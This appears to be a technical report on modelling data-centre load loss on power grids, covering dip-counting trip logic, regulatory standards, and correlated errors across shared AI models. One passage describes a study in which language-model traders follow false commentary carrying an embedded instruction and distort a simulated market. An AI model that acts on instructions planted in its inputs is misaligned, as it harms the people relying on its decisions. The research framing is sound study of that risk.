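| 4 | End B recloses | 21.28 | 50 ms | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | End A recloses | 76.25 | 66 ms | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | End B recloses | 81.67 | 59 ms | 2 | 2 |

With the typical values, a site transfers at the third dip, 15.86 seconds after the first. In the recorded event, about 1,260 MW, 84% of the total, also dropped at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The text of NERC's review links this dip to the third reclosing attempt, but the timetable shows it was the second reclose at one end of the line. Anyone rebuilding the event should use the timetable.

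The same timestamps show what other settings would have done:

| Setting | Result on 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|
| 3 dips in 60 s | Transfers at the third dip |
| 3 dips in 15 s | Never transfers |
| 3 dips in 16 s | Transfers at the third dip |
| 4 dips in 60 s | Transfers at the fourth dip, 5.4 s later |
| 5 dips in 60 s | Never transfers |
| 3 dips in 60 s, ignoring dips of 100 ms or less | Never transfers |

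The 15-second window keeps the site connected by a margin of less than a second, so the site would disconnect if the utility reclosed slightly faster. A four-dip threshold only delays the loss. If a region's sites were split equally between thresholds of two, three, four, five and six dips, all with a 60-second window, the load would disconnect in three steps of 20% each, and 40% would stay connected.

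The last row resembles a change that some facilities have since made. Cheerla reports that they now count only dips below 0.85 pu that last longer than six cycles (100 milliseconds at 60 Hz). None of the July dips lasted that long. But the relays took 5.9 cycles (98 milliseconds) to clear the fault that caused a similar event on 17 February 2025, so this setting would have had almost no margin.

The utility could also have changed its reclosing settings. Cancelling the separate attempts at end B would not have helped, because the third dip came from end A. Stopping after the first reclose would have limited the event to two dips, but that setting would leave a line out of service whenever a fault takes more than half a second to clear itself. NERC advises utilities to consider the risk of load loss when they configure reclosing.

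A good match with one event doesn't prove that the settings are right. With a threshold of three, any window of 15.86 seconds or more predicts the same loss at the same moment, so a 20-second window and a 60-second window fit the event equally well. Sites also differ. Cheerla describes one in Ohio that stayed connected through four dips below 0.9 pu because its logic counted them differently.

### Two waves: 22 July 2026

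On 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the account of PJM, the grid operator, and findings that the utility, Dominion, marked as preliminary.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
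| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips |
| 07:56:33 | First loss, 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses, trips and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | Second loss, 1,099 MW |

According to PJM, the first loss of data centres led to the second by raising voltage on the lightly loaded network, which prompted more sites to switch to backup power. On this account, the first loss was a correlated response and the second was a cascade. In the two-run test, only the first loss would still occur when the sites receive a voltage unaffected by other sites' departures.

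The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, and Dominion's figures show a fall of 3,869 MW in its own zone. Some load may have returned between the waves, or the measurements may differ. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM cut generation and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

A small model shows how the spread of settings decides the size of a second wave. Suppose 3,000 MW has already left, another 3,000 MW is still connected, and the voltage stands at 1.08 pu. Each further 1,000 MW lost raises it by 0.02 pu. The remaining sites have upper voltage limits spread evenly between 1.05 and 1.15 pu, so 30% of them, or 900 MW, leave first. That raises the voltage by 0.018 pu and pushes out another 540 MW. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before, and the total approaches 900/(1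 − 0.6) = 2,250 MW. The multiplier is

g = k · L · f,

where k is the rise in voltage per megawatt lost, L is the load that was still connected after the first wave, and f is the density of settings (here 1/0.10 per pu). If the limits were packed between 1.05 and 1.10 pu, g would be 1.2 and the wave would not stop until every site had gone. If every limit were 1.09 pu, nobody would leave at all.

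Real grids also have equipment that brings voltage back toward normal. Dominion says that automatic switching of capacitor banks and its operators' actions corrected the high voltage. A model without those controls would overstate the second wave.

The cause of the first wave is less certain than its size. The reclosing attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault, almost exactly as in 2024. If each attempt caused a dip, a site counting three dips in a minute would have transferred at 07:56:25, eight seconds before the recorded loss. Neither PJM nor Dominion has named dip counting as the cause, and the log may not be accurate to the second. The relays cleared each fault in two to three cycles, so sites that ignore dips shorter than six cycles should not have counted any of them. Perhaps few sites had changed their settings to ignore such short dips, or another part of their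 protection reacted.

The second wave also has another possible explanation. The line reclosed twice more shortly before 07:57:40, and a site set to transfer after five dips in 90 seconds would have left the grid at about that time even without an overvoltage. The rise in voltage after the first loss makes PJM's explanation more likely, but only records of why each site transferred could confirm it.

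### The earlier lesson from solar panels

Germany's solar installations faced the problem of identical settings. The rules required small installations to switch off as soon as the grid frequency, normally 50 Hz, rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there were few installations, but by about 2011 there were so many that a brief rise in frequency could have removed more generation at once than the European grid kept in reserve. From 2012, a regulation made local grid operators responsible for resetting many existing inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, to a range of cut-off frequencies. New inverters had to reduce their output gradually.

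Spreading the settings works well for frequency because each inverter that switches off lowers the frequency, making the next one less likely to switch off. It would work poorly for short circuits. In July 2024, the fault took the voltage to 0.40 pu or lower before any site could react, which is below the whole range in the earlier example.

The remedy for voltage dips is ride-through, which means staying connected through dips of a specified depth and duration. American inverters also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Mandatory rules followed. *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (2026) cites NERC standard PRC-029-1, which sets voltage and frequency limits for inverter-based generators. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) draws a parallel with the 2003 North American blackout, when generators'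 protection settings, each sensible on its own, together took large amounts of generation offline.

Data centres are now becoming subject to similar rules. Texas has applied ride-through rules to large electronic loads since 1 August 2026. NERC's board adopted its first standards for computing loads on 26 October, but they are not yet enforceable. PJM does not expect minimum ride-through levels until 2027.

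The number and timing of repeated dips will matter a great deal. Cheerla summarises a draft Ontario rule that requires sites to ride through two disturbances within 30 seconds, and a Finnish specification that requires them to ride through ten faults within 90 seconds. A site that disconnects at its third dip could meet the Ontario draft and still behave as the Virginia sites did in 2024, but it could not meet the Finnish specification.

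### What a simulation needs

The modeller should give each site its own setting at the start of a run and keep it throughout. A common shortcut is to flip a coin for each site at each dip. With 100 sites of 30 MW and a 50% chance each, the average loss is 1,500 MW and the standard deviation is only 150 MW, so a loss of 3,000 MW almost never happens. If all the sites share one unknown setting that has a 50% chance of lying above the dip, the average loss is the same, but the loss is 3,000 MW half the time. Since the true distribution of settings is unknown, the modeller should also vary its centre and width between runs, and give sites with the same owner or design the same setting. Sites that share a learned model would form a similar group.

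A policy that responds only to the present voltage cannot count dips. It needs a stored list of recent ones, so the action becomes a = π(o, m), where o is the observation and m is the memory. Many planning models have no such memory. NERC now directs planners to model large computing loads with PERC1 or a model at least as capable. PERC1 has thresholds, timers and a gradual return to the grid, but Cheerla's review finds that it can't represent dip counting.

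Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models are more detailed and calculate the voltage waveform itself. *Open-Source Multi-Fidelity EMT Modeling of Data Center Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) provides free EMT models with logic for disconnecting and reconnecting. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) models a 100 MW facility that changes its supply mode according to voltage, and reports close agreement with PERC1. That agreement is a useful check on the software, but both models could still be wrong about a real building.

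Capturing these voltage dips requires time steps well below a second. A simulation that samples the voltage once a second has only a 4% to 7% chance of catching each of the July 2024 dips. It can't catch both of the first two, which began 0.53 seconds apart, and with NERC's timestamps it catches at most two of the six, so the counting scheme never triggers. Even a 10-millisecond step can't reliably separate a dip of 98 milliseconds from one of 100, a difference that decides whether some sites count the dip. The modeller can limit the short steps to a detailed network model run around each fault, then pass the slower simulation a list of the dips at every site, with their times, depths and durations.

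Typical PERC1 settings reconnect the load within about 25 seconds. For the 1,260 MW that disconnected at the third dip in 2024, that would mean less than 9 MWh of missing demand, compared with 2,520 MWh if the load stayed off for two hours. Cheerla lists return times from under a minute to several hours, and notes that backup generators typically have to run for 20 to 30 minutes once started.

Load can disturb the grid a second time when it reconnects. The share of load that has returned by time t is the cumulative distribution of the sites' reconnection delays, so identical delays also make the load return in a single step. If 100 sites of 30 MW all wait exactly 20 minutes, 3,000 MW returns at once. If their delays are spread evenly between 10 and 40 minutes, load rises by 100 MW a minute, which power stations can follow much more easily. NERC found no significant reconnection problem in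 2024 but warned that an uncontrolled return could cause one.

A simulation with all four features would still need testing against an event not used to set its parameters. Cheerla found no published case of a model of a specific data centre, fixed in advance, passing such a test. In one study he reviews, a standard load model with default settings missed the measured current by 112% in a deep dip. Refitting the model to that event cut the error to 9%, but the researchers refitted it for every other event too, so the study doesn't show how well the model predicts. The Virginia records would allow a better test, because a modeller could fix the counting rule using July 2024 and then predict the loss of February 2025, provided the owners say which sites changed their settings in between.

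## Controllers whose logic the owner does not disclose

The voltage-dip counters in the Virginia data centres are set by a few numbers in a settings file, but NERC learned about them only by asking the owners after the 2024 disconnection. Even if the owner of the battery disclosed the weights of the neural network trained to control it, they would not show what the network will do.

Withheld logic is readable, but the modeller does not have it. Examples are the firmware inside a vendor's power supply, the trip settings a customer chose, and a company's trading code. The logic of a trained network is unreadable, so if a vendor sells one as a sealed product, the modeller would still be unable to read its logic after the vendor disclosed it.

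| Remedy | Withheld logic | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Owner hands over code or settings | The modeller can read the rule | The modeller can run the network but not read it |
| Vendor supplies a compiled model | Reproduces the rule if version and settings match | Reproduces the network, including its behaviour in untested conditions |
| Bench test of the real device | Finds thresholds and timers | Checks only the conditions tested |
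| Harsh default assumption | Limits the risk and rewards disclosure | Limits the risk, but the owner may have no answer to disclose |
| Replay of recorded events | Rules out many possible settings | Checks only the recorded conditions |

If the controller is a neural network, the owner's best option is often to limit its output with a fixed rule and disclose the rule. For example, if simple code keeps a battery's output between 0 and 50 MW whatever the network commands, a modeller can run an envelope model with those limits. The tests described earlier for learned policies still apply within the limits.

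Owners may not know about some of their controllers' behavior, so they can't disclose it. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes a large load in Texas whose consumption swung by about 40 MW. Recorders taking 1,200 samples a second showed the current oscillating at about 23 Hz, and the oscillation never appeared below 320 MW. The cause was old firmware on some of the equipment, and the site ran at full power after an upgrade. A questionnaire about trip settings would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the manufacturer's firmware.

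### The penalising default

A planner who can't get a controller's logic from its owner must still assume some behavior for it. In its *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT recommends two sets of runs for a new large load whose ride-through capability is uncertain. In the first, the new load and all nearby large loads stay connected through every disturbance, which tests whether the grid can support them. In the second, they may trip, which tests how much load the grid could lose and whether the voltage then rises too far.

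For the second set, planners may use the owner's own settings if the owner can justify them. If the settings of a data centre or cryptocurrency mine are in doubt, planners can assume that it trips when the voltage drops below 0.75 pu for 20 milliseconds or longer, and that it does not return during the simulation. As a formula,

trip if v < 0.75 pu for at least 20 ms; load afterwards = 0.

ERCOT took the figures from a curve that the computer industry publishes to show which voltage disturbances its equipment should tolerate. ERCOT says field observations so far generally support the assumption, but they may not cover ordinary data centres well, because all the events behind a similar figure in ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* involved cryptocurrency sites.

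The Virginia records, which come from another grid, allow a rough check:

| Event | Default predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 0.72 pu for 67 ms | All load lost | About 20% lost |
| Same site later, 0.75 pu for 75 ms | No load lost | All load lost |
| July 2024, six dips to 0.25–0.40 pu | All load lost at the first dip | Most of the loss came at the third dip, 16 seconds later |

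The second row is a borderline case, since a reading of 0.749 pu would have reversed the prediction. Still, it shows that the default is not a worst case. The default also has no upper voltage limit, so it can't produce a second wave like the one PJM described in July 2026.

The default gives owners a reason to document their equipment. Suppose the grid around a planned 300 MW data centre can safely lose 1,000 MW in one fault, and planners already assume that 800 MW nearby would trip. Without documents for the new site, the assumed loss is 1,100 MW, and the owner may face a delay or a smaller connection. If the owner shows that the site stays connected in every disturbance studied, the assumed loss remains 800 MW. In Power Magazine, Savalia, the Amazon engineer, calls such default numbers "penalizing by design" and urges data centres to replace them with better ones.

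He also treats a relay setting in a NERC document, 0.85 pu for 30 seconds, as a default of the same kind, but NERC gives it only as an example of how a relay model works.

The incentive to disclose works only for owners whose equipment is better than the default. Suppose ten sites have trip thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95 pu, where a higher threshold means a more sensitive site. If the default is 0.75, the five owners below it gain by disclosing. The other five gain nothing and stay silent. Their thresholds average 0.85, so planners who apply 0.75 to them will underestimate the loss. A default of 0.90 would give eight of the ten owners a reason to disclose, but it would overstate the risk from sites whose owners cannot find the documents.

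Other details weaken the incentive further. When ERCOT published the recommendation, it had not yet decided what counts as justification. An owner who replaces a generic model with a detailed one may also have to repeat the stability study. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), the transmission company leading the study decides whether this is necessary.

### Compiled models and tests on real hardware

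A manufacturer can let planners run its control code without showing them the source code by compiling it into a file that a simulator can load. At each time step, the simulator passes in the voltage, and the file returns the current that the device would draw. Engineers call this a black-box model, and it can contain all of the product's logic.

Like any copy of a controller, the file has to match the installed firmware and settings. It usually represents only one piece of equipment, but a data centre's response also depends on transfer switches, cooling and generators made by other companies.

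Site-specific models often don't exist yet. In its *PGRR Comments* (2026), the grid operator ERCOT recommends building a model in PSCAD, an electromagnetic transient simulator, from the best information available and refining it as manufacturers supply data. ERCOT and Texas A&M University have also published free models of large electronic loads, but ERCOT warns on its *Large Load Modeling* page that these do not represent specific plants.

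A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the physical controller instead of a model file. Engineers connect the controller's inputs and outputs to a computer that simulates the grid in real time, so it responds to simulated voltages as if they were real. The test runs the actual firmware, including any bugs. It is slow because a rule with a one-minute window takes a minute to test.

Such a test can also go wrong if the device has memory. Suppose a tester knows that a power supply's trip threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.90 pu. Halving the range with each test would locate the threshold to within 0.01 pu in six tests. The true threshold is 0.52 pu, but the device also transfers at the third dip below 0.90 pu within a minute.

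1. The tester applies a dip to 0.70 pu, and the device stays connected.
2. Ten seconds later, it also stays connected at 0.60 pu.
3. Ten seconds after that, it transfers at 0.55 pu because of the counter.

The tester wrongly concludes that the threshold lies between 0.55 and 0.60 pu. A tester who waited two minutes between dips would find the right threshold but never discover the counter. Finding both requires testing with single dips and rapid sequences, and the tester has to suspect that a counter exists.

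Testing a complete site is harder still. NERC's May 2026 guidance, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, recommends raising and lowering the voltage by 10% where possible, with the computers installed and running. A 10% reduction brings the voltage down to 0.90 pu, whereas the dips of July 2024 reached 0.40 pu or lower. The test can catch wiring mistakes and unusually sensitive settings, but it can't show how the site would behave during a nearby short circuit.

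Planners also have to decide what a model must do to pass. One company asked ERCOT to confirm that a model passes if it meets the required performance, even if the timing and shape of its recovery differ from the example curves. That is a reasonable test of compliance, but a model can pass it without matching the real site's behavior, so planners also need measurements from the site.

### Replaying a recorded disturbance

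Validation by replay compares a model with a real event. A fault recorder at the site's connection to the grid stores the voltage and current during a disturbance. The modeller then feeds the recorded voltage into a model of the site alone and compares the power it draws with the recorded power. A common score is

E = √( Σ(P̂ₜ − Pₜ)² / ΣPₜ² ),

where Pₜ is the recorded power at time t and P̂ₜ is the model's. Yazdanpanah (2025) describes ERCOT's use of this method to check models and their parameters and to find the causes of oscillations. Engineers fill gaps in the data with typical values.

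The score depends on how much uneventful time the recording includes. Suppose a 100 MW site disconnects for ten seconds. A model in which the site stays connected has an error of 45% over a one-minute recording but only 13% over ten minutes. Comparing the time and size of each disconnection separately avoids this.

A mismatch proves that something is wrong with the model, the settings or the recording. A match is weaker evidence because many wrong settings can reproduce one event, as with the dip-counting windows. For example, a site might have one voltage threshold with ten possible values, from 0.50 to 0.95 pu in steps of 0.05, and one timer with twenty possible values, from 10 to 200 milliseconds in steps of 10, which gives 200 combinations. The site trips if the voltage stays below the threshold for at least the timer's length.

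| Recorded event | Site's response | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 pu for 100 ms | Trips | 70 |
| 0.80 pu for 60 ms | Stays connected | 52 |
| 0.70 pu for 50 ms | Stays connected | 42 |

ERCOT's default fits the first two events but not the third. Recorders should also store disturbances in which nothing happened, because these ruled out 28 combinations of settings. Even after matching all three events, the settings could still be 0.65 pu with a 10-millisecond timer or 0.95 pu with a 100-millisecond timer, which give opposite predictions for a dip to 0.90 pu lasting 150 milliseconds. If the model also allowed a dip counter, far more combinations would fit, and single dips could not rule out many of them.

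The modeller can keep every combination that fits the replay and run the regional simulation with each of them. If all 42 give an acceptable result, the remaining uncertainty does not matter for that question. A trained network offers no short list of combinations to narrow down, and three matches are weak evidence that a model of it will match a fourth, different disturbance.

Replay also cuts the feedback between the site and the grid. The recorded voltage already includes the effect of the real site's actions, so a model that disconnects at the wrong moment still receives the correct voltage afterwards. Yazdanpanah points out that the simpler models used in grid studies leave out fast controls and oscillations below the grid's frequency, so they could not reproduce a 23 Hz oscillation, whatever their settings.

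### What NERC and FERC require

For years planners lacked both the settings and the recordings. ESIG says ERCOT had limited means to investigate these events because large loads were not registered market participants. In December 2025, ERCOT's *Large Electronic Load (LEL) Modeling Approach and DWG Survey Document Update* described the existing standard load model as inaccurate for data centres and reported that no standard replacement was available yet.

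NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest type, on 4 May 2026. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. NERC lists seven "Essential Actions", several of which deal directly with undisclosed logic:

- Planners should collect each site's backup-power settings and the voltages and delays at which it leaves and returns.
- They should treat a change in those settings as a reason to review their studies.
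- Transmission owners should check that their models match the sites as built.
- They should install fault recorders or get access to existing ones.

The recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer questions about their progress by 3 August, but the actions are not compulsory, and NERC can't penalise recipients for ignoring them. The alert went to grid companies, not to data centre owners, who hold most of the information.

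The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, followed with an order on 16 July. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), directs NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. FERC also expects new registration rules by that date and a plan for a second round of standards by 1 March 2027. It supported NERC's timetable but wanted more certainty than a voluntary one offered. The order places no direct duty on data centres, which will face obligations only once they must register and FERC has approved the standards.

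NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), apparently the filing that the commissioners ordered. Brinckman (2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*), of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, expected approval in the first quarter of 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through provisions in November, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* gives the July disconnection as the reason.

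Brinckman summarises three draft standards from August. The first covers connection studies and models, the second operating data and communication, and the third the coordination of protection settings and the recording of disturbances. The first borrows from an existing NERC standard on validating models, although *PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (Sreenivasachar, 2026), a set of slides from May, had listed validation as a possible topic for a later phase. Ride-through is still left for later.

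The size threshold determines who has to disclose. NERC first proposed 20 MW, then raised it to 50 MW, for sites connected at 100 kV or above. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the threshold was still 50 MW in October. Brinckman reports NERC's estimate that this would cover 86% of the data centre load expected by the end of 2027, leaving out about 11,000 MW. The 60 or so loads that dropped in July 2024 averaged only 25 MW each. Some may belong to larger sites that would qualify, but much of the load lost in a similar event could be at sites that don't have to report their settings.

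### The owners' objections

Trade secrecy, the most obvious objection to disclosure, is a weak reason to withhold a trip threshold or a timer, which reveal very little about a company's products. A black-box model protects the manufacturer's code. The objection is stronger for other items on NERC's list, including a site's expansion schedule and how its use divides between tasks such as AI training and cryptocurrency mining, because competitors would value that information. Planners do need growth forecasts for future years, but they could often measure how fast a site's load changes without knowing what it computes.

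The security objection is serious because a file showing that 1,000 MW leaves the grid after three short dips would help an attacker who can cause dips. NERC's rules protect confidential information in responses to its alert. However, ERCOT makes the local transmission company responsible for distributing load models and has it consult its neighbours, so a setting may end up on many computers. Planners could reduce the risk by sharing combined models of an area, though these are harder to check against any one site.

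Savalia's list of costs in Power Magazine includes fault recorders, tests with the computers running, firmware that vendors never designed for adjustment, and design changes that take years. Most of these are costs of riding through disturbances, and recording the present settings costs far less. But disclosure carries a legal risk. The law firm Snell & Wilmer warns in *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that protection settings and controls may have compliance consequences. An owner who reports a setting may have to keep it, or go through another study to change it.

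Planners have a stronger case than owners over the disclosure of protection settings. They need only a few numbers, and when they guess wrong, other customers bear much of the harm. Their case for seeing trading code is weaker, because the code may change every week and loses its value if rivals see it. Without the code, planners can still use an envelope model to check whether a battery's trading could overload a line.

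Utilities also withhold logic. Savalia asks them to publish the reclosing sequences on the lines that feed data centres, because an owner can't coordinate a dip counter with an undisclosed sequence. An owner who had known the sequence in 2024 could have predicted that the counter would disconnect the site.

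## Different sectors relying on the same model or supplier

Even if every owner disclosed its settings, planners could miss that a grid operator, a water company and a warehouse chain all buy demand forecasts from the same vendor. Each company knows its own supplier, but usually nobody compares suppliers across companies.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. It can last for years without doing harm. In a common-mode failure, several components fail together because they share a cause, setting or part. A flooded cable tunnel or identical trip settings can cause such a failure, as can a shared algorithm. In herding, decision-makers copy or react to one another, as when warehouses order more because they see others doing so. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes conformity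 among language-model agents, which arises while they interact, from monoculture, which comes from the system's design, usually a shared base model.

Three changes to a simulation help to tell the causes apart:

| Change | Joint failures that should stop |
|---|---|
| Cut the communication between decision-makers | Those caused by herding |
| Give each decision-maker its own data | Those caused by a shared input |
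| Give each decision-maker a different model | Those caused by monoculture |

Using different models in different sectors may not prevent shared failures, because different models can make the same mistakes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) therefore lists the adoption of one model across critical infrastructure separately from the synchronised failure of several models.

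### The argument that sharing raises systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of failures that affect a large part of a system at once. The argument that monoculture raises it has three premises:

1. Components that share a model, data or a supplier make correlated errors.
2. Correlated errors do not average out.
3. Losses in infrastructure grow faster than the number of simultaneous failures.

If all three are true, sharing raises the expected loss, provided each component still fails as often as before. This condition is easy to overlook, and companies often choose a large supplier because it fails less often than a system they would run themselves.

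### Do shared components make correlated errors?

There is strong evidence that language models, including those from different companies, tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. Good models agree mostly because they are both right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among the 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among the 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which was lower because most of those questions had ten options.

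Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no published link between them. A buyer who picks two leading suppliers for variety may get less of it than expected.

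*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate in a specialised field. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. People as well as models choose tempting wrong options, and a mistake in the answer key causes several correct models to be marked wrong in the same way. Legal and general-knowledge exams are also only a rough guide to how models forecast demand or order stock. Language models used in infrastructure would probably make correlated errors, but nobody knows how strong the correlation would be.

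Training separate models does not necessarily remove the risk of shared failure. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all fail on the same case. If the failure comes from randomness in training, another run with a different seed may get the case right. If the dataset lacks the information, every run is likely to fail, and only more data will help.

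Suppose floods make up 1 in 1,000 of the records available for training pump controllers. A dataset of 1,000 independent records has a 37% chance of containing no floods, in which case every controller trained on it may fail in the next flood. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Sharing a small dataset is harmful, but separate datasets are not clearly better than a large shared one. If five vendors each collect 1,000 records, the chance that all five have no flood is 0.7%, the same as for a pooled set of 5,000, but there is a 90% chance that at least one vendor has none. Pooling the records would give every vendor a better controller without making it more likely that all five lack floods.

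### Do correlated errors average out?

Suppose N models each make an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The average error then has variance

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second leaves a floor of ρσ², which no number of models can remove.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured both quantities for language models acting as traders. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how much of its trading the price gap explained, then compared the remainders. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

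| Number of models | Variance of the average, ρ = 0.48 | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Even an unlimited number of these models is worth only about two independent ones, since 1/ρ is 2.1.

The correlation was higher between models with better scores on general benchmarks, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent observations and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per model in each scenario, which removes random variation and makes the models look more alike than single decisions would. The leftover part includes sensible reactions to a price trend, which good traders would share, so it is not all error.

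The formula is simple algebra, but it matters only where errors add up in one quantity, such as the total demand on a grid. If the demand errors of 100 buildings each have a standard deviation of 1 MW, the total error has a standard deviation of about 10 MW when the errors are independent and about 70 MW when the correlation between them is 0.48. In the correlated case, the grid operator needs far more reserve.

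Errors do not average out in this way across separate services, because a bakery's good forecast does not help a hospital. The chance that the services fail together matters more. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random.

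Voting among models can also be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. Using one language model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. If a second language model is used to veto a controller's actions, a simulation should not treat the two models' errors as independent.

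### Traders with a shared source of false information

Correlated behaviour can also be useful. In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Language-model traders, which received a noisy signal of the true value, shared the market with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. Each simulated market used only one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

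The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between the two was $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet scored highest of the three on the general benchmarks, but it traded the most cautiously and so corrected the price most slowly.

In the third experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and vague, the language models still improved the market. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower estimate. When the true value rose to $120, a trader who believed this would have valued the asset at no more than $96 and sold it at $100. In a market with only language-model traders, the average gap between price and true value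 was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three when the commentary was vague.

The design leaves it unclear how much of this is due to monoculture. The commentary contained an instruction, so the experiment partly tested whether models follow instructions in their input. Every trader also received the same false text, so traders running different models would also have sold if they followed it. Ross and colleagues could have tested for monoculture by giving the same commentary to a market that mixed several models, or by giving each trader different commentary. They used a market with one asset and ran each condition with only three random seeds, or five in the second experiment. They say it is an open question whether the pattern holds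 in other domains.

The experiment is still a useful warning for infrastructure simulations. A shared forecast can make a group of controllers perform better in every ordinary test and much worse when the forecast is wrong. A modeller who tests the group only with accurate forecasts will conclude that sharing is safe.

### Do losses grow faster than the number of failures?

Sharing a model or supplier matters when services can stand in for one another, because a single fault can close several of them at once. Suppose ten hospitals each have 100 patients and 115 beds, and a software fault closes some of them. If one hospital closes, the other nine have 135 spare beds, enough for its 100 patients. If two close, the remaining eight have only 120 spare beds for 200 patients.

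| Hospitals closed at once | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 195 |
| 5 | 425 |

Ten closures would leave all 1,000 patients without a bed if they happened on the same day, but none if they happened on ten different days. Simultaneous failures can also overwhelm power reserves and repair crews, because planners size them for a few failures at a time.

When one activity needs several services at once, losses grow more slowly than the number of failures. Suppose a shop needs both its payment system and its stock system to open, and each fails on 1 day in 1,000. With separate suppliers and independent failures, the shop closes on about 2 days in 1,000. If both systems depend entirely on one supplier and always fail together, it closes on 1 day in 1,000, so sharing a supplier roughly halves the loss. If the second system were instead a backup for the first, sharing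 a supplier would raise the chance of closure on a given day from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

So the conclusion depends on both how the services are connected and how reliable the shared supplier is. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of services that fail together, and ten separate systems each fail on 1 day in 1,000. A single supplier for all ten would then have to fail on no more than about 1 day in 10,000 to keep the expected loss the same. A large cloud company may well achieve that, but relying on it would still concentrate the loss in a few very bad days, which are harder for a region to cope with than many days of small losses.

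### When a better algorithm makes the group worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. If both use the algorithm, they get identical lists, and the second firm to hire has to take the next name. Ranking the candidates itself would have given the second firm a second, independent opinion of those who remained.

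For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which rankings closer to the truth are more likely, each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If both switch, their two hires are worth a total of 123.6 on average, compared with 124.2 when each firm uses its own ranking.

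Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which this happens. The effect tends to be small, about 4% in one of their examples and about 0.2% in an example with three firms. It disappears if the algorithm is much better than the firms' own judgement, and it never occurs under one common model of ranking errors.

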